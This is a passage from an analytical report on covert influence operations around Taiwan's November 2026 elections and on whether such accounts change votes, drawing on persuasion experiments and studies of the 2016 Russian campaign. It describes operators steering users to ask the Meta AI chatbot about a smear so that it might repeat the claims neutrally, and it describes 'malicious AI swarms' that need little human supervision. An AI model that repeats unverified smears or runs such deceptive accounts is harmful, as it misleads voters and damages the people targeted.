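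Tu Sheng-tsung, a scholar quoted by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk the day before the vote, said the story started in early November on Dcard, a Taiwanese forum. It then spread to PTT, Threads and X, while an overseas website, registered through a service that hides the owner's name, kept publishing new instalments. On X, an anonymous "Blue Sky" account published 47 posts that used AI images and text to hint, without real evidence, at sex scandals involving several DPP politicians.

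The instalments used nicknames for people in politics, the media and business, and encouraged readers to identify them. Readers compared clues and compiled summaries for each other, so they did much of the accusing themselves. A related site called "Taiwan Archive" presented screenshots of a conversation with the chatbot Grok as if they authenticated a recording. It also warned that archiving something did not confirm it was true.

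About 90% of the posts in the case came in the last 72 hours before the election, according to SETN. That is compatible with Tu's account of an early November start, since a rumour can circulate quietly for weeks before someone promotes it heavily. The late burst left almost no time to rebut the posts or to have them removed under the deepfake law.

The 641 coordinated accounts posted little on Facebook but commented heavily under other people's posts. An account with no followers and an almost empty profile may still reach thousands of people by writing 50 comments under a popular politician's post. The accounts also moved from one political issue to another, which suggests that their operators had not created them just for this smear.

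Some of the activity encouraged users to ask the Meta AI chatbot about the story. Taiwan AI Labs saw this as a way around moderation. A comment such as "ask Meta AI who Blue Sky is talking about" contains no accusation that a moderator could remove. If the chatbot searched the web and found mostly the smear, it might repeat the claims in a neutral tone, and some users would trust them more because of that tone.

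AI played a part in the pictures and in how readers looked for answers, but this does not show that AI was running the 641 accounts. People could have written all the comments.

### Does "highly localised" mean domestic?

Taiwan AI Labs called the operation highly localised because no Chinese state media took part and few of the posts came from abroad. These facts make a Chinese operator less likely but do not rule one out. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would have good reason not to involve state media. The low overseas share also depends on accurate location data, and the Chinese network that Meta removed in March had connected through Taiwanese addresses.

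Other details make a Taiwanese organiser more likely. The rumour started on a local forum and hinted at people through nicknames, which requires knowledge of Taipei's political and media circles that staff in a Hebei office would find hard to fake. Spreading false rumours about a candidate is a crime in Taiwan, so a Taiwanese organiser would also have a reason to register the website abroad and hide the owner's name.

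A domestic origin is therefore more likely than a foreign one, but the evidence does not identify the organiser, who could be a rival's campaign, a supporter acting without the campaign's knowledge, or someone with a personal grudge. Newtalk's headline blamed online armies working for the KMT and the Taiwan People's Party, which goes beyond the evidence in its article. Tu said the hundreds of deepfakes that the BBC and *The Reporter* had linked to China did not justify concluding that foreign forces were behind "Blue Sky". He added that, until an official examination was complete, people could read the material as an AI fake or as a real victim's complaint.

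The operation may have had more than one source. A Taiwanese person could have started the rumour and foreign accounts joined later, just as Chinese media exaggerated the older Taiwanese rumour about TSMC. The low overseas share suggests any foreign accounts played a small part, unless they were well disguised.

On December 6 the DPP's China affairs department described fake accounts and AI videos as part of serious foreign interference in the elections, SETN reports. It asked the government, platforms and civic groups to work across party lines to trace the money and networks behind such activity. Investigators who assume the funder is foreign could miss a Taiwanese one, and the Taiwan AI Labs findings are a reason to look for both.

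### Why the counts differ from Meta's description

Meta had described the accounts it removed in November as low-quality fakes that had not posted about the elections and mostly had no followers. Little in either of the December reports matches that description.

| Who reported the accounts | Number | Platform | Main activity | Suspected origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese government | nearly 2,700 | Threads | everyday posts, then politics, according to officials | China, or possibly Russia |
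| Doublethink Lab | 100 with view counts, from a larger set | Threads | criticism of the DPP | China |
| Taiwan AI Labs | 641 | Facebook comments | spreading the "Blue Sky" smear | highly localised |

The simplest explanation is that these were mostly different accounts. The government's list was made up mostly of new accounts with numbered names, which a search can find even if no one reads them. Doublethink Lab's 100 accounts had evidently survived long enough to attract an audience. The Taiwan AI Labs accounts were active in Facebook comments, and Meta's statement was about accounts on Threads.

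Timing could also explain part of the gap. Meta replied by November 20, before the last week of the campaign and before most of the "Blue Sky" posts. After Meta deleted the accounts, similar ones that the government had missed could have turned political.

A Threads account with no followers can still get many views. Criticism of the DPP is harder to reconcile with there being no election posts at all, unless Meta defined election posts more narrowly than the lab did.

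Meta may also have missed political posts by some accounts, or the lab may have mistaken some Taiwanese critics for Chinese operators. Meta is best placed to check, because it could compare the lab's 100 accounts with its own login records and the list it received from the government.

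## Whether such accounts change votes

CNA reported 25 million views of posts from suspected Chinese accounts, which suggests that many people saw them, but seeing a post does not necessarily change how someone votes. There is no published estimate of how many votes the 2026 accounts changed. The available evidence comes from experiments with persuasive AI, which found sizeable effects, and from studies of real influence operations, which mostly did not.

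### Persuasion in a conversation

The best evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from experiments in which people chatted with it. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chats raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

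The two figures measure different things, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will probably still vote for Trump. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote, and those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were three points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The gap in similar comparisons was eight to ten points in Canada and six to nine in Poland. Because the two chatbots in each comparison argued for opposing sides, each had a smaller effect on its own. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chats raised the share of participants who intended to vote for Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chats raised Trump's share by 1.4.

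A much larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 19 AI models could change the policy opinions of 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained a month later.

Instead of chatting with an AI, some participants read a 200-word message written by one, which is closer to reading a post on Threads. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% with another, or about three points in each case. This implies the message alone moved opinions by roughly seven points. AI-written text can therefore change people's views without a conversation, at least when researchers pay them to read it.

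Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point on average. Tailoring messages to one person, the ability in the GoLaxy documents that caused the most alarm, may therefore matter less than people feared.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a second team led by Hackenburg found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. But when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words at human speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. They think AI persuades mainly by making many factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they are accurate. A short Threads post has room for few such claims, and a person wrote the posts on the "cyberborg" accounts in the Vanderbilt study.

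The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of posts fades at a similar rate, an attack on the DPP in February would have lost most of its effect by November. The effect of posts from the last three days, when most of the "Blue Sky" smear appeared, had no time to fade.

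### From a paid chat to a feed

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot their attention. A Threads user may look at a post for only a second, and may also see a news story that contradicts it. Both of Hackenburg's teams doubt that many people would hold long political conversations with AI outside a paid survey. The 2026 paper adds that, for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

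The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People who follow a fake persona that has posted about breakfast shops for months get no such warning, so they may be less on guard and easier to persuade.

Fake accounts can also work in groups. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a type of group they call a malicious AI swarm in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026. Its AI-controlled accounts keep their identities over time, work towards a shared goal in varied language, adjust to people's reactions and need little human supervision. A swarm could make an opinion look far more popular than it is, and people often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it. For example, one stranger who says she won't vote is easy to ignore, but 30 apparently unconnected people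 in the same city who say so might make not voting seem normal.

Schroeder and colleagues, who include Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, say these harms depend on conditions such as how platforms rank and moderate posts. Investigators have not shown that any of the accounts found in Taiwan met the article's definition, so the article is better evidence of what future operations could do than of what happened in November.

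### Russian accounts in the 2016 American election

The most thorough study of a real operation is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). Staff of the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, posed as Americans on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and matched each person's answers with the posts that had appeared in their feed.

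Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million American users could have seen at least one of the Russian operation's posts. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and people who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Most of the posts therefore went to people who already favoured Trump, the candidate Russia was trying to help. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

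The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions or votes. They estimated a change of −0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote compared with no exposure, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.78. This makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out an effect of half a point, enough to decide a very close race.

The results may not carry over to Taiwan. The researchers looked only at Twitter and did not examine images or videos, which were a large part of the Taiwanese campaigns. They also could not assign exposure at random, so they don't present the relationship as causal. Their respondents saw most of the Russian posts because someone they followed had reposted them, while Threads often shows people posts by strangers. This could spread exposure more widely in Taiwan, although recommendations based on what people already like could concentrate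 it again.

### Effort and impact

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta writes, "Evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." Her example is a set of six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections and linked to China and Iran. They had posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. The number of tweets alone might have made the networks look like a serious threat to the elections.

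Likes are an imperfect measure, because many people read posts without liking them and fake accounts can like each other's posts. DiResta also notes that one of the Iranian networks gained some attention. But it would be surprising if posts that changed many minds almost never got a like.

More recent Chinese operations have had similar trouble finding an audience. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed the ChatGPT users who were writing posts against American data centres. DiResta reports that OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful reach beyond the operation's own accounts. Nearly three months later X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but only about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy. A Clemson University researcher who reconstructed part of that network found that it had essentially no audience. DiResta considers this lack of reach typical of Chinese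 operations over the past seven years.

Some of the Taiwanese campaigns drew more attention than the examples from the United States, so those examples may lead people to underestimate them. The AI videos attacking DPP politicians drew millions of interactions and tens of millions of views. But interactions and views only measure attention. Someone might share a video of President Lai in a McDonald's uniform because it is funny, without changing their opinion of him.

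ASPI judged that the January 2024 campaigns in Taiwan probably had minimal impact. For *Fabricating the Facts*, Schneider (2026) interviewed Taiwanese fact-checkers, analysts, educators and officials, and concluded in February 2026 that AI was "not yet a major factor" in the spread of disputed information in Taiwan because low-tech methods still worked. He was comparing AI with older techniques, so his conclusion doesn't mean that covert campaigns had no effect. He also warned against underestimating AI, and his interviews took place before the autumn campaign and its AI videos.

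### A worked example

A rough calculation shows when a small effect could decide an election. It uses invented numbers for the people reached and persuaded, but the actual margin from Yunlin, the closest race of November 28, which the DPP won by 173 votes. That was about 0.05% of the total, so around 350,000 people voted there.

Suppose that posts attacking the DPP reached 20,000 of those voters, counting each person once however many posts they saw. Suppose also that the posts led a net 0.1% of them, or 20 people, to switch from the DPP to the KMT. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 40 votes:

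change in margin = 2 × voters reached × net share who switch

If the same 20 people stayed home instead, the margin would change by only 20 votes. The table also includes a larger effect of 0.7%, which Eady and colleagues cite for Facebook advertisements and campaign videos. They suggest it might be an upper limit for the Russian posts.

| Yunlin voters reached (invented) | Change in margin if 0.1% switch | Change in margin if 0.7% switch |
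|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 votes | 70 votes |
| 20,000 | 40 votes | 280 votes |
| 50,000 | 100 votes | 700 votes |

The posts could not have moved 173 votes with the smaller effect, even if they had reached 50,000 people, but reaching 20,000 would have been more than enough with the larger one. If the posts spread evenly, reaching 20,000 voters in Yunlin would mean reaching roughly 700,000 across Taiwan. That is possible with 25 million views, but nobody has published how many different people saw the posts.

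The DPP won Yunlin, so attacks on the party can at most have reduced its lead there. The KMT's narrowest win in a big city was in New Taipei, by 2.96 points. Even if every voter there had seen the posts and 0.7% had switched, the margin would have changed by only 1.4 points. The accounts are therefore unlikely to have decided any of the KMT's big-city victories. They could more plausibly have affected who won the last seat in a council district.

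The calculation leaves out people whom the posts pushed the other way. If 40 readers switched to the KMT and 30 others, annoyed by an obvious fake, switched to the DPP, the KMT would gain a net ten voters. The posts may also have reached mostly KMT supporters, who would have voted for the party anyway.

### Keeping people at home

An operator may be able to influence an election just by discouraging people from voting. Some of the accounts that Taiwan flagged to Meta reportedly posted that they would not vote. Persuading a DPP voter to stay home helps the KMT half as much as converting one, but it may be easier, because the voter doesn't have to support a party they dislike.

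The studies offer little evidence that this tactic works. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points among supporters of the candidate they promoted, but did not significantly lower it among the opponent's supporters. However, most participants had already said they were certain to vote, and people don't always do what they say in a survey. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between the Russian posts and Clinton supporters switching to Trump, switching to a smaller party or not voting.

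Turnout figures can't settle the question for Taiwan, because nobody knows what turnout would have been without the posts. Close races, the weather and well-known candidates also affect turnout.

### Division and distrust

Covert accounts can also make political disagreements more hostile. Chen Fang-yu, a political scientist at Taiwan's Soochow University, told a forum in October that disinformation posts use personal attacks and provocative messages to deepen existing divisions, according to Chew. An operator with this aim might attack both camps and would not care much who won.

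Schneider describes a false rumour from late 2023 that the government would let 100,000 Indian men into Taiwan. Racist posts claimed that the men would turn the country into a "sexual-assault island". Officials noticed that many of the posts had very similar wording and suspected fake accounts or paid commenters. The *China Times*, which Schneider calls a pro-China outlet, picked up the rumour. Even if foreign accounts started or spread it, the rumour relied on prejudice that already existed in Taiwan.

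The effect of such posts on hostility is hard to measure. Eady and colleagues found no link between seeing the Russian posts and how far apart people thought the two American candidates were on the issues. But people who agree on that distance can still differ in how much they hate the other side.

Fake accounts may also be meant to lower trust in democracy. According to Chew, Kuo Shih-chieh of the National Police Agency said that many false posts unrelated to the election were meant to make people doubt the government and the democratic system. A rumour about food safety could do this without naming a candidate. But a real food scandal, such as the one over cooking oil in 2026, could also lower trust, so a fall in trust during the campaign would be poor evidence that fake accounts had caused it.

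### When publicity adds to the problem

News about interference may itself reduce trust. People who hear that thousands of accounts are fake may start to doubt real strangers online or the fairness of an election. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure because it can cause as much confusion as a successful deception. Eady and colleagues warn that a foreign campaign may succeed through the domestic reaction to it, even if its posts persuade nobody.

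The American experience suggests that beliefs about interference can go beyond the evidence. CSMaP's *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated* quotes Joshua Tucker, one of Eady's co-authors, contrasting the widespread belief that the Russian posts affected the election with the small group of people heavily exposed to them.

Publicity can also give politicians an excuse to ignore real complaints. After X's announcement about the data-centre posts, some American politicians spoke as if all 200,000 accounts had been manufacturing opposition to data centres. DiResta objects that many Americans are genuinely concerned about electricity prices, and says some people on the left made the same mistake about "Russian bots" after 2016.

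Schneider thinks words such as "battlefield" and "frontline" increase anxiety and division and so help the people behind the false information. He recommends humour and a calmer tone. This is sensible advice for headlines, but officials still have to tell voters when a deepfake is spreading. DiResta also argues that even failed operations are worth disrupting.

These arguments are plausible, but none of these researchers measured how the news of November 2026 affected trust in Taiwan. Reports would probably be less frightening and do less harm if they gave the size of the audience along with the number of accounts, as in "Taiwan finds 2,700 fake accounts, most with no followers."

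### What it would take to measure an effect

To find out whether such accounts change votes, researchers would need to know which posts appeared in which people's feeds. Only Meta has this information for Threads, and it would have to share it in a way that protects users' privacy. Researchers would also need to survey the same people, with their consent, before the campaign and after the vote, and ask where they live, whether they voted and for whom. Because Taiwan's ballot is secret, researchers would have to rely on people's own answers.

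Comparing people who saw the posts with people who didn't would be misleading. Threads' software probably shows attacks on the DPP mostly to people who already enjoy them, and those people would be more likely to vote KMT even without the fake accounts. The most reliable test would be for Meta to hide the suspected accounts from a randomly chosen half of users for the last month of the campaign. But Meta would have to leave known fakes visible to the other half, which would be hard to defend. A more acceptable method would be to use accidental differences in timing, for example if Meta deleted one network in October and a similar one only after the election.

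Even a perfect experiment would need a very large number of people. If the vote is split about evenly, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 3.92 / d²

where d is the difference in vote share between the two groups. An effect of one percentage point (d = 0.01) would require about 39,000 people in each group, and an effect of half a point about 157,000. For a tenth of a point, the researchers would need almost four million in each group, out of 19.6 million registered voters. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote would reduce these numbers, because it would explain much of the variation in their final choices.

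In Yunlin, 87 people switching sides would have reversed the result. That is about 0.025% of the county's voters, a shift far too small for any realistic survey to detect.
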